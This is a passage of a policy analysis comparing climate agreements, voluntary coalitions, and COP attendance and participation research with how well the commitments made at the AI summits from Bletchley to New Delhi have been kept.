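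The Paris Agreement probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can reliably say how much. Its design is better judged by whether each round of plans improves on the last, and the recent record is poor. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. It estimates 2.6°C of warming if countries meet all their 2030 and 2035 targets, a figure that didn't change after the latest round of plans. UNEP estimates that the plans would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Even the least demanding path to 1.5°C, which first overshoots it, would need a 45% cut.

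The countries were late, but most eventually did what the Paris Agreement legally requires. The cycle has failed on how much governments promise, which they left to their own judgement.

### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first exit in 2017, it took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined about three months later. Trump began the second exit in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The IEA treats the second exit as abandoning both of Biden's targets, set in April 2021 and December 2024. The December 2024 plan was among the few submitted before the February 2025 deadline, but by that deadline the new administration, which would have had to carry it out, had already said it was leaving the agreement. In January 2026 Trump also ordered his government to leave the 1992 climate convention.

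Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C to projected warming. The effect on the UN's tally of planned cuts looks larger. The UN's October 2026 synthesis found that submitted plans would cut emissions by only 6% from 2019 levels by 2035. The previous year's estimate was 10%, partly because UN staff still counted the American plan and modelled the many plans that countries hadn't submitted. American emissions will probably rise more because of the domestic policies Trump has repealed than because of the withdrawal, since the targets were never binding.

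The rest of the Paris Agreement has held up well. The agreement had 195 parties in February 2025 and 194 in March 2026, by the IEA's count, so no other country seems to have followed the United States, the largest historical emitter, in leaving. More than a hundred countries filed their plans after Trump began the withdrawal, and the reports and expert reviews continued without American help. Under Kyoto, by contrast, several countries used the American refusal to ratify as an argument for avoiding new targets.

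One reason for the difference is that a country has little need to leave an agreement that lets it set its own target. Canada left Kyoto to avoid a bill. In 2026, Climate Action Tracker listed Canada, with the United States and New Zealand, among the countries rolling back their climate policies at a "staggering" level, but Canada remains a party to the Paris Agreement.

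## Voluntary coalitions launched at climate summits

Coalition pledges, the voluntary promises made outside the negotiated text, are the closest climate counterpart to what AI companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi. Governments and companies have announced hundreds of such schemes since 2002, and researchers who checked several large samples found that most produced little. Those with staff, a budget, a dated target and regular reporting did better, although it's hard to tell how much those features caused the difference.

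### The Johannesburg partnerships

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, governments relied heavily on voluntary partnerships to carry out what they had agreed. UN agencies, governments, companies and charities registered more than 340 partnerships with the UN. *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) reviews the results, using figures from a 2012 book that Pattberg co-edited.

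More than five years after the partnerships began, about 38% had little or no measurable output, according to the book's chapter *The overall effects of partnerships for sustainable development: more smoke than fire?* (2012). Of those that had produced something, about 42% were doing work with no direct connection to their stated goals. In total, 211 partnerships (over 60%) were inactive, had produced nothing or were doing something other than what they had announced.

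Many of these partnerships barely existed as organisations. Only 15% had a budget plan, 23% had office space and 30% seemed to have any staff. Partnerships of this kind can work. Pattberg and Widerberg cite Gavi, which helps poor countries vaccinate children, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber. But anyone could register a partnership in Johannesburg and then do nothing. Critics of a similar UN scheme for companies use the term "blue-washing" for signing principles a company never intends to follow in order to benefit from the UN's good name. Pattberg and Widerberg wanted the UN to give officials the power to vet partnerships before endorsing them.

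### How the Chan study scored initiatives

The most direct evidence on climate summits comes from Chan, Hale and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits*, which appeared in the journal Nature Climate Change. They examined 276 initiatives in which companies, cities and other groups cooperate on climate, and compared what each one produced with what it said it did. Their measure, *function-output fit*, works like this:

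1. Researchers record an initiative's functions, such as training people, setting standards or building infrastructure.
2. Each year they look for outputs that they can attribute to the initiative, such as courses, published standards or new solar panels.
3. They score how well the outputs fit the functions, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a full fit.

For example, an initiative that promises training and public campaigns should hold courses and produce campaign material. If it only launches a website, it scores badly.

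Initiatives from later summits performed no better than those from earlier ones, so organisers don't seem to have learned much from experience. Chan and colleagues did find that initiatives tended to do better when the summit concentrated on certain themes and when its organisers emphasised minimum requirements for how an initiative should be run.

*Global Climate Action 2022* (Kuramochi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey by some of the same researchers, found weaker results. It covered 601 initiatives that began in 2013 or later and counted 85% as still active, but found that about 60% had produced no relevant output. An initiative with no relevant output could still count as active if its target date was 2022 or later.

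The share of initiatives with high scores had also fallen since 2019. Kuramochi and colleagues suggest that the pandemic stopped some work and that initiatives had already done the easy things. Only 25% of the 36 emissions-cutting initiatives that began in 2021 had arrangements for monitoring their progress, compared with 51% of older ones. The researchers checked within about a year of the launch, so some of the newer initiatives may have added monitoring later.

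A high score is fairly weak evidence that an initiative has reduced emissions. An initiative that trains a thousand engineers gets credit for the courses even if none of the engineers cuts emissions. The Global Data Lab's *Climate Cooperative Initiatives Database* describes the score as the likelihood that an initiative will meet its goals, which seems too generous for a measure of output alone. A low score is more informative, because an initiative that has produced nothing relevant is unlikely to have changed anything.

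### Features that went with delivery

Kuramochi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that summit organisers should require coalitions to have dedicated staff or a secretariat, report regularly, have a credible budget and be open to new partners. Pattberg and Widerberg list nine conditions, some of which cover the same areas of staff, money and reporting. They also stress precise goals, because nobody can check compliance with a vague one.

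Sander Chan co-edited the 2012 book, led the 2022 study and helped write the larger survey, so these sources aren't independent of one another. But a separate team in India found a similar pattern. *Ten Years of Paris Agreement* (Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma, 2025) covers 203 initiatives, announced from 2015 to 2024, in which national governments played a key part.

| Status of the initiative | Share of the 203 |
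|---|---|
| Reached its stated goals | 5% |
| Gives regular updates on progress | 39% |
| Some activity, but only occasional updates | 32% |
| Nothing after the first announcement | 6% |
| Stalled or inactive | 17% |

Many of the initiatives have goals for 2030 or later, so the 5% figure does not mean that the rest have failed. About 80% of those that reached their goals had targets with an amount and a date, compared with 47% of the whole sample. More than 70% of those giving regular updates had organisational and monitoring arrangements, while only 14% of the stalled ones had monitoring arrangements. Only 28% of all the initiatives had a budget.

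Some of this evidence is circular, because Manimaran and colleagues put an initiative in the second group if it published regular updates, and an initiative with monitoring arrangements will publish updates almost by definition. The figure for targets doesn't have this problem, but it rests on about ten initiatives. Causation could also run the other way, since donors prefer to fund projects that already look likely to succeed. Hiring staff and setting a deadline won't make an initiative succeed if its members never intended to act.

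Company pledges can coincide with large changes when members set their own measurable targets. Ruiz Manuel and Blok (2023), in *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress*, looked at 102 of the largest members of schemes such as the Science Based Targets initiative, in which companies set goals for cutting their emissions. From 2015 to 2019, these companies' combined emissions from their own operations and purchased energy fell by 35.6%. However, most of the fall came from a few high-emitting companies, and some of it might have happened without any pledge.

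### The Global Methane Pledge

Britain, the host of the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, pushed hard for coalition pledges. Kuramochi and colleagues estimated that if every country joined twelve of the Glasgow initiatives and fully complied, they would close about 11 billion tonnes of the 15-billion-tonne gap between 2030 emissions under national climate plans and a path to 1.5°C. The countries that had actually joined would close only about 5 billion tonnes, even if they all complied. Countries also tended to join the pledges that were easiest for them to keep. For instance, most members of an alliance against coal power relied on coal less than other countries did, and many already planned to phase it out.

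The two best-known Glasgow pledges, on methane and forests, attracted far more countries. Neither required governments to make a plan before joining, and a government that made one could still leave its methane emissions or deforestation uncut.

Under the Global Methane Pledge, governments agreed to take voluntary action towards cutting the world's emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. Just over 100 countries joined at first, and 159 countries and the European Commission have now joined. Their share of global methane emissions is nearly half according to Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline*, and 61% according to Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) in *Global Methane Pledge*. China, India and Russia have not joined.

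The 30% target is global, and no country has its own share to meet. Hoppe and Scheewel of the NewClimate Institute think this probably encouraged governments to sign. When Australia joined in 2022, its government stressed that the pledge was "aspirational" and "non-binding" and ruled out new laws or taxes to cut emissions from livestock. Agriculture produces about half of the country's methane. Australia still has no separate methane target, and its government expects emissions to fall by only 1.5% between 2020 and 2030.

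Governments plan for methane cuts much more than they did before the pledge, but their plans are still too weak. IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, reported in *Policy action key to unlocking cost effective methane reductions* (2025) that 65% of the Paris Agreement's parties had included methane measures in their climate plans by June 2025. In October 2026, IIASA's *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026) estimated that global methane emissions would fall by 11% by 2030 if governments carried out their methane plans in full, which is just over a third of the cut they promised together.

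Governments aren't carrying out the plans in full either. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025) estimates human-caused methane emissions at about 352 million tonnes in 2020 and projects that they will rise 5%, to 369 million tonnes, by 2030 under current laws. That is less than the 9% rise forecast in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *World Is Off Course on Pledge to Slash Heat-Trapping Methane* (2025). Part of the improvement comes from new waste rules in Europe and North America, and part from slower growth in some gas markets, which can hardly be attributed to the pledge.

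Hoppe and Scheewel's comparison of ten large emitters that had signed the pledge with ten that hadn't offers no sign that it helped. Average yearly emissions rose from 2020 to 2024 in nine of the signatories and seven of the others. Twenty countries are too few to show that the pledge made no difference, and emissions figures for some of them are poor.

Cost is only part of the explanation, because IIASA estimates that a 22% cut is possible at relatively low cost. Companies could profit from some of the cuts in fossil fuel production, since they can sell the gas they stop leaking. Cutting emissions from cattle and rice fields is harder.

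Nigeria is one of the more encouraging cases. It introduced methane regulations in 2023, two years after it joined the methane pledge, and Hoppe and Scheewel think the pledge sped this up. But Nigeria had been working with an international clean air coalition since 2012, so it was probably already more willing to act than most members. Its data are also too unreliable to show how much the regulations have cut emissions.

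On 12 November 2026, at a meeting beside the climate summit in Antalya, philanthropic funders promised more than $480 million for cutting methane and similar pollutants, according to Xinhua's *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants* (2026). China co-hosted the meeting although it has never joined the Global Methane Pledge. It adopted a national methane plan in 2023, whereas Australia, which has joined the pledge, has no comprehensive one.

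### The promise to end forest loss

More than 140 leaders, whose countries hold over 90% of the world's forests, promised in Glasgow to "halt and reverse forest loss and land degradation by 2030", according to the UK government's *World leaders summit on ‘Action on forests and land use’*. It was at least the third such promise in a decade, after the Bonn Challenge in 2011 and the New York Declaration on Forests in 2014, in which governments and others pledged to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020. Governments that had missed an earlier target could sign a later one without explaining why they had missed the first.

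This time some governments did set up a body, the Forest and Climate Leaders' Partnership, to coordinate the follow-through. In *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use*, Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) rate its organisation highly, praising its transparent governance and budget. But only 39 governments and other members have joined it, compared with the 143 governments, plus the EU, that back the declaration. In April 2026 the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank, was still calling for a designated leader to take the 2030 target forward, in *The Roadmap for Halting and Reversing Deforestation and Forest Degradation by 2030*.

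Planning was difficult from the start because the leaders hadn't specified whether countries had to stop clearing forest altogether (no gross loss) or could keep clearing it as long as they planted as much elsewhere (no net loss). Within days, an Indonesian official called the commitment "unfair", and the government said it was aiming for no net loss. A new plantation holds less carbon and far less wildlife than an old rainforest, so the choice of target makes a large difference to what a country has to do. Indonesia hasn't joined the partnership, and its loss of primary forest fell from 2016 to 2021 but has increased since.

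Colombia's president, Iván Duque, announced at the summit that his country would protect 30% of its land by 2023. According to Hoppe and Scheewel, it missed the target. But deforestation there has fallen significantly since 2022 under his successor, Gustavo Petro. The change of government seems to have mattered more than the pledge, which was the same under both presidents.

Global deforestation has hardly fallen in recent years. People cleared about 8.1 million hectares in 2024, compared with 8.3 million a year in 2018–2020, according to Mongabay's *Global goal of zero deforestation by 2030 is severely off track* (2025). The figure should have been down to 5 million by 2024. The UN's food agency, which measures deforestation differently, estimates 10.9 million hectares a year from 2015 to 2025. It reports a long decline since earlier decades but agrees that countries are off track (Dwyer,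 2025, *UN report*).

Signing seems to have made little consistent difference here too. Among ten signatories with large forests, Hoppe and Scheewel found that deforestation fell in five and rose in five between 2020 and 2024. It changed little in the ten non-signatories they examined. The partnership is well organised, but that hasn't been enough. Staff and a budget help a coalition to produce things but don't guarantee success, because a secretariat can't stop a farmer from clearing land if the farmer's government won't.

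### The Seoul and New Delhi commitments against the same list

| Feature | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working for the group as a whole | None | None reported |
| Shared budget | None | None reported |
| Dated target | Yes, a published framework by February 2025 | Usage findings by June 2027; no date reported for language testing |
| Public reporting | Each company promised to report on itself, in any format | Expected through existing channels, such as the OECD's common questionnaire |

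The companies' promises have half the features at best. The missing budget probably matters less for them than it did for the Johannesburg partnerships, because a rich company can pay its own staff to write a safety framework, and the Seoul signatories each promised to assign people and resources to the work. The target is also better than the methane one, because each company had to publish its own document and couldn't rely on others to meet a collective total. This may be the main reason twelve of the twenty did publish. The lack of shared staff has mattered more, because no one had the job of following up with the eight companies that published nothing.

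On Chan's measure, the Seoul commitments would probably score fairly well. Most signatories produced the safety frameworks they had promised, whereas many climate initiatives produced no relevant output. But the measure does not count the frameworks' effects, and the methane pledge shows that countries can write plans that fall far short of what they promised together. The companies' New Delhi promise to publish usage data could score well just as easily.

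Adding the missing features wouldn't require a treaty. Kuramochi and colleagues recommend that climate summit organisers ask initiatives for evidence of progress, or of enough staff and money to make progress, before giving them a place on the programme. The UN has since begun requiring new initiatives to meet specific criteria before they join its official climate action agenda, according to UNFCCC's *COP30 Action Agenda Outcomes Report* (2025). Switzerland could apply the same rule in Geneva in 2027 by giving a place on the programme only to companies that have published what they promised to publish in Seoul and New Delhi.

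## Whether larger summits keep fewer promises

Attendance at the COPs has grown more than fortyfold since the 1990s, and the AI summits have grown even faster. Many attendees think these events have become too big to work well. Research suggests they are right about the quality of the talks, but nobody seems to have tested whether governments and companies keep fewer of the promises they make at larger summits. The record of the AI summits shows no clear sign that they do.

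### How many people came

McGinnis's analysis of a University of Delaware dataset of attendance lists found that fewer than 2,000 people attended some of the earliest COPs. The normal size of a COP then doubled after each of Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, the three meetings meant to produce a treaty, according to *Quo Vadis COP?* (Müller, Allan and colleagues, 2024), a report for ecbi, a group that supports climate negotiators from developing countries.

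| COP | Registered in person | Attended |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the earliest, 1990s | Not given | Under 2,000 |
| Usual size between Kyoto (1997) and Copenhagen (2009) | Not given | About 5,000 |
| Paris, 2015 | Not given | Almost 30,000 |
| Usual size, 2016–2019 | Not given | About 20,000 |
| Dubai, 2023 | Not given | 83,884 |
| Baku, 2024 | 66,778 | 54,148 |
| Belém, 2025 | 56,118 | 42,618 |
| Antalya, 2026 | 92,934 at the start | Final count pending |

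The table somewhat overstates the growth because the recent totals include support staff and the host's guests, while the older figures mostly cover governments, campaigners and journalists.

Registrations are also a poor guide to attendance. Eco-Business' *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* provisionally ranked Belém as the second-largest COP, with 56,118 people registered. The final count in UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025) was 24% lower. For Baku, the final count was 19% lower than the registrations in Eco-Business' *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP29?*.

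COP31 in Antalya may not have broken Dubai's attendance record. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) called it potentially the largest COP ever, and registrations had reached 102,610 by the sixth day, according to TRT Haber's *COP31 rekora gidiyor*. But if the same share of registrants stayed away as at Baku or Belém, about 71,000 to 83,000 people attended.

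The AI summits started much smaller. About 150 representatives attended Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Seoul was probably no bigger, though the organisers don't seem to have published a headcount. Its leaders met online, and sources told Daily Sabah beforehand that far fewer leaders and ministers would take part than at Bletchley. Paris had more than 1,000 participants, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

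The next summit, in New Delhi, had more than 250,000 registrations by its opening day, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Over 2.5 Lakh Register for AI Impact Summit* (2026). During the week, India's IT minister said nearly 250,000 visitors had already toured the exhibition, most of them under 30 (Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026)). The government later put in-person attendance at about 600,000, in NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The summit lasted six days, so that total may count some people more than once.

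### What research on very large COPs has found

To find out why COP delegations had grown so much, Müller and colleagues digitised the participant lists of five COPs from 2015 to 2023, and of the smaller technical meetings that negotiators hold in Bonn in the middle of each year. If countries were sending more people because there was more to negotiate, the agendas and the Bonn delegations should have grown too. But the agendas had hardly changed since 2019, and the Bonn delegations had stayed about the same size throughout.

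Much of the growth came from leaders and the people who followed them. Müller and colleagues estimate that a president or prime minister who went to Dubai added about 49 people to their country's delegation, making it roughly two-thirds larger. They attribute this to a "fear of missing out", though they concede that some of the 49 were security guards and press staff who had to be there.

They also describe "summit nostalgia". Countries that sent large delegations to Paris in 2015 cut them for the COPs of 2017 and 2019, which had no leaders' summit, then sent large ones again to Sharm el-Sheikh and Dubai. The sizes of the Paris and Sharm el-Sheikh delegations explained 56% of the variation in delegation size at Dubai, and adding the 2017 and 2019 figures explained almost nothing more. This is good evidence that leaders' summits increase attendance. "Nostalgia" is only a guess at the motive.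 ecbi had been proposing smaller COPs since 2021.

Walker and Groen (2025), in *Access and meaningful participation of non-state actors in the UNFCCC process* (Climate Policy), studied the campaigners, researchers, businesses and cities that attend UN climate talks without being parties to the treaty. More of them now come, but side-event slots and negotiators' time are limited. According to *Is it time to downsize the COPs?*, a summary from IÉSEG, Walker's business school, crowding has lowered the quality of their participation and widened the gap between what newcomers expect and what they can do. Many ask for a role in making decisions, but they are bound to be disappointed because governments run the process for themselves.

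Neither study compares the size of a COP with whether anyone kept the pledges made there, and neither do other critics of large COPs. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in 2024 that "bigger doesn't necessarily mean better", according to The Irish Times' *Climate Cops hitting peak capacity may prompt scale-back of UN negotiating process* (2024). Oxford Climate Policy's *Procedural justice and (in-) equitable participation in climate negotiations* says that smaller COPs would be fairer and would "hopefully" lead to better outcomes. Both may well be right, but neither claim is a research finding.

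Chan and colleagues came closest to testing whether larger summits keep fewer promises when they scored voluntary climate initiatives from successive summits, but they did not compare the scores with attendance.

### How size could affect follow-through

Müller and colleagues describe one plausible way in which a large summit could produce more broken promises. When tens of thousands of people and many world leaders attend, the public expects big news, but most COPs since Paris have had only technical work to do. Hosts launch partnerships and declarations to meet that expectation, and no one systematically checks them afterwards. Meanwhile, the reports that show what countries have actually done go largely unnoticed.

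Their evidence that larger summits launch more initiatives is mixed, though. Glasgow and Dubai launched many, but Sharm el-Sheikh, which was larger than Glasgow, launched few. They conclude that the number of launches depends on the host's will, priorities and diplomatic capacity.

A large audience might also help, because it makes failure more embarrassing. Müller and colleagues rely on this effect in their proposal to split the COPs into three events. Negotiators would meet in Bonn, where the conference centre holds 5,000 people, and the trade fair would be held elsewhere. In years when national climate plans are due, leaders would meet at the deadline, nine months before the COP, because few would want to turn up without a plan.

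Gathering leaders hasn't worked on its own, however. The hope at Glasgow was that their presence would push countries into stronger plans, but Müller and colleagues report that it didn't. The Paris AI summit also had a large audience and fell on the day of a deadline, but according to CSIS, the companies that had written safety frameworks used the stage to show off new products instead. An audience puts pressure on participants only if the organisers remind it of their earlier promises.

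### The crowd and the people who write the text

Most people at a summit take no part in negotiating its commitments. For the UN climate summit (COP), Müller and colleagues count as core negotiators the delegates who attend both the COP and the preceding Bonn meeting. Since 2015 there have been between 1,300 and 1,600 of them, regardless of how many people attended the COP. In Dubai they made up less than 4% of the people with government badges.

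The UNFCCC's final list for Belém includes 7,527 government delegates and 8,979 people on "overflow" badges, which let governments bring extra guests. Another 10,786 people at Belém were technical staff, security, volunteers and the like. Walker and Groen want governments to limit or abolish overflow badges because many holders play no active part in the negotiations.

A large crowd can still hinder negotiators. Many deals start with a chance meeting in a corridor, and negotiators at the largest venues report missing meetings because the rooms are too far apart. At the UN's biodiversity summit in Cali in 2024, governments ran out of time and suspended the talks without agreeing how to pay for conservation. They reached a deal on funding at a much smaller session in Rome the following February. This is a rare case of the same governments negotiating the same dispute at both a large and a small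 meeting, although they also had almost four more months to prepare for the second.

The link between size and results is less clear for the climate COPs. Governments agreed for the first time on a transition away from fossil fuels at Dubai, the largest COP with a final attendance count. Carbon Brief reported that they failed to agree on the proposed pact at Antalya, which may have been almost as large. The climate scientist John Sweeney told The Irish Times that the underlying problem is the need for unanimity. That rule is as old as the COPs.

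Crowding matters less at the AI summits, because in both Paris and New Delhi officials had nearly finished the declaration days before the opening. In New Delhi the organisers also kept the crowd away from the leaders by closing the summit to the public for restricted sessions on 19 February, the same day the companies' commitments were announced.

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House as the summit began, predicted that New Delhi would probably not produce a meaningful agreement on governance because it was "too crowded a platform". The summit did not produce one. If crowding weakened the declaration, it did so through the number of governments and subjects involved in the drafting. The quarter of a million visitors to the exhibition can't have weakened it, because diplomats had already written the text.

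The large attendance also did not mean that more people had a say. Alanoca and Okolo cite the figure of 600,000 participants but complain that the organisers physically excluded civil society groups.

### The AI summits by size and result

| Summit | People | Promise | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 | A scientific report on AI risks | Kept; an edition before or at every summit since |
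| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 | Government testing of models before release | Half kept; access still depends on the companies |
| Seoul, 2024 | No headcount; probably no more than Bletchley | Companies to publish safety frameworks | Ten of the original sixteen on time |
| Seoul, 2024 | No headcount; probably no more than Bletchley | Governments to propose shared risk thresholds | Missed |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 | A fund for public-interest AI | Launched with $400 million announced; amount paid unclear |
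| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 | A coalition on sustainable AI | Launched with 91 partners; effect unclear |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 250,000 to 600,000 | Charters, shared libraries and other documents | Most published within about three months |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 250,000 to 600,000 | Companies to publish usage findings | Due June 2027 |

The number of partners in the Paris coalition comes from Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026).

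The table doesn't show that small summits do better. The one promise that governments plainly failed to keep comes from Seoul, probably the smallest of the four. Paris and New Delhi have no failure as clear, mainly because their participants promised little that anyone could fail to do. Counting broken promises would make the large summits look more successful than they were, for the same reason that perfect compliance did so for Kyoto.

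Results also varied within a single summit. At Bletchley, the same 150 people made one promise that was kept and another that was half kept. At the two-day Seoul summit, most of the companies met their deadline, but the ministers missed theirs. The size of the summit can't explain either difference. It probably mattered more whether those who made a promise could keep it without anyone else's agreement.

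A small meeting doesn't guarantee continuity either. According to the UK government's summary, the Bletchley participants discussed ambitious ideas such as putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing and treating models as dangerous until their developers prove otherwise. They agreed to revisit these ideas at the next two summits, but the statement leaders signed in Paris contains little trace of them.

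### Why four summits cannot settle it

Even a clear pattern in the table would prove little, because other things changed as the summits grew. The agenda widened from the risks of frontier AI to almost every subject related to AI. The number of governments endorsing the main text fell from 28 at Bletchley to 10 in Seoul, then rose past 80 in New Delhi. The United States changed president between Seoul and Paris, and the new administration disliked much of what the old one had signed. With four summits and at least four things changing, nobody can work out how much each affected whether promises were kept.

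CSIS argues that inviting more than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries made consensus in Paris much harder. But a smaller guest list would not have changed American objections to the wording, and a year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration at a far larger summit.

The agenda had also started to widen before attendance grew. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as the priorities for Seoul, the second summit, although Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* describes safety as the sole focus of the first two.

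Paris and New Delhi are the best pair for isolating the effect of size, although their headcounts measure different things. Both summits had broad agendas and dozens of signatories, and both took place under the same US administration, but New Delhi's headcount was at least 250 times as large. Their promises were about equally loose, which suggests that the larger crowd did little harm. However, the Paris figure covers participants in the summit itself and probably leaves out many people who went to the more than 100 side events in the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* programme, while the New Delhi figure is mostly visitors to an exhibition.

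The companies that signed at New Delhi have until June 2027 to publish their usage findings. If they all do so on time, the largest AI summit will have a better record on a dated promise than Seoul. But the New Delhi promise is easier to keep, and at least seven of its signatories had already published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

The climate summits could provide a much better test. Researchers could compare scores like Chan and colleagues' with the attendance figures that the UN publishes for every COP. Attendance has both risen and fallen, dropping from nearly 84,000 in Dubai to about half that in Belém, which would help to separate the effect of size from that of time. Researchers would still have to allow for the presence of leaders, who both attract the crowds and launch many of the initiatives.

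## Whether wider participation weakens pledges

The number of governments and companies that shape and sign a summit's pledges is separate from its attendance, which can reach a quarter of a million without adding a signatory. At the AI summits, pledges with fewer signatories haven't reliably been stronger. Many scholars of international agreements think that each country promises less as more countries join, but researchers who tested this on a large set of treaties found only part of the expected effect.

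### Share, depth and compliance

An effective climate agreement needs broad participation, high ambition and enough compliance. Tørstad (2020), in *Participation, ambition and compliance*, calls the difficulty of getting all three at once the "effectiveness trilemma". One simple way to combine them is to multiply:

effectiveness = share of the problem covered × depth × compliance

For emissions, the share is the signatories' percentage of world emissions. Depth is the cut they promise beyond what they would have made anyway, and compliance is the fraction of that cut they deliver. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

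| Illustrative case | Share of emissions | Depth | Compliance | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Twenty large emitters | 80% | 15% | 100% | 12% |
| The same twenty, keeping half their promise | 80% | 15% | 50% | 6% |
| A few very willing countries | 20% | 20% | 100% | 4% |

An agreement among the twenty large emitters achieves more than twice as much as a worldwide agreement, even though it leaves out most countries. It keeps this advantage as long as its members deliver at least 42% of what they promised. Emissions could rise in the countries left out, for instance because factories move there, but they would have to rise by 35% to cancel the advantage.

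This assumes that the twenty would promise 15% while the whole world would promise only 5%. If the twenty promised less than 6.25%, the universal deal would be better.

### Why a smaller group might promise more

Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, starts from the political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", under which an agreement that needs every country's consent goes no further than the least willing one will accept. Victor proposed involving only the countries that matter most and making more use of nonbinding promises, high-level conferences and reviews, which had worked for the countries around the North Sea. The AI summits have the conferences and the nonbinding promises but no reviews.

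About twenty countries produce 75% to 80% of global emissions, according to an estimate by the writer Moisés Naím that Falkner (2015) cites in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*. Falkner examines three arguments for small groups, often called "climate clubs", and finds some merit in each, but less than their supporters hope.

Small groups can bargain more easily because they have fewer interests to reconcile and can talk in private. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, two weeks of talks among all countries failed to produce a treaty, and then a handful of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short accord. But they managed it by leaving out the hardest question, how to divide the emissions cuts. Even a small group, if it includes every big emitter, includes the ones that don't want to act.

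Benefits reserved for members can attract countries to an agreement. The world trade system began in the 1940s with 23 countries and had 161 members by 2015, partly because outsiders wanted the lower tariffs. A stable climate doesn't give countries the same reason to join, because those that did nothing would benefit too. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a tariff of about 2% on imports from countries outside a climate club. Falkner doubts the tariff would make them join. When the EU tried to include foreign airlines in its carbon market, the United States, China and India fought the plan.

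Giving the great powers a special role might keep them interested in the wider process and get them to accept special responsibilities. But developing countries tend to see great-power groups as a way of excluding them.

Small groups can also fail. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, which President George W. Bush's administration launched as a small alternative to Kyoto, lasted five years and had little visible effect on emissions. Its leading governments weren't convinced that they needed to act quickly. Falkner thinks clubs work best among countries that already agree, but such a club may cover too little of the problem, as in the last row of the table.

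### How one country can block a COP text

The UN climate talks come close to the situation Underdal described. Countries were supposed to adopt rules of procedure at the first COP, in 1995, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. According to Petri and Karlas's *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* (2025), Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed majority voting, and the parties still haven't adopted the rules. They follow the draft rules, except the one on voting.

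Decisions therefore need consensus, which chairs usually take to mean that nobody has voiced opposition. Any government can block a text, so the text often contains only what the most reluctant government will accept. Chairs have occasionally declared a decision adopted despite a few objections. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed writing majority voting into the convention, but they didn't get enough support.

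According to Petri and Karlas, defenders of consensus argue that it respects national sovereignty and the equality of states, and that governments are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted. The last claim is plausible, but it rests more on the judgement of scholars and officials than on measurements of compliance. Developed countries such as the United States have also worried that large coalitions of developing countries would outvote them. Countries sometimes use their veto to seek a stronger text, as when the EU, Britain and others rejected the Antalya pact because they thought it too weak. They ended up with no pact.

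The AI summits have no such rule. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it, and the others can go ahead, as they did in Paris.

### A test on 211 treaties

If deeper agreements deter countries from joining, treaties with demanding features should have fewer members. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tests this on 211 global environmental treaties. It compares how many countries ratified treaties with and without certain features, controlling for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

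| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, which could be chance |
| Enforcement | 6% more, which could be chance |
| A way of settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid for all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Specific targets discouraged countries from joining, as the theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement didn't. Aid made a very large difference, though the 648% figure looks too big to be the effect of aid alone, and treaties meant for the whole world may be more likely to include it. Bernauer and colleagues expected a secretariat to attract countries, and they suggest that the ambitious treaties were the ones that set one up.

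This suggests that organisers could add monitoring to AI pledges without losing many signatories. But Bernauer and colleagues concede that much of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be nominal, in which case countries had nothing to fear from it. They could also only study treaties that governments had concluded, so any negotiation that collapsed over inspections is missing. Countries may also ratify a treaty without obeying it.

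Theory doesn't always favour small groups either. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off between breadth and depth appears only if all members must accept the same policy. If each can set its own level, a reluctant newcomer doesn't weaken the others' commitments. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents an economic model in which broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

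The Paris Agreement is the largest real example of letting each member choose its own target. In 2020 Tørstad judged it an important improvement on business as usual and, after interviewing 21 negotiators and observers, rated the prospects for compliance as moderately good. Since then most countries have filed their plans, usually late, but the plans have remained weak. Gilligan's result may explain why nearly every country could join without weakening anyone else's target, but it is no reason to expect high targets.

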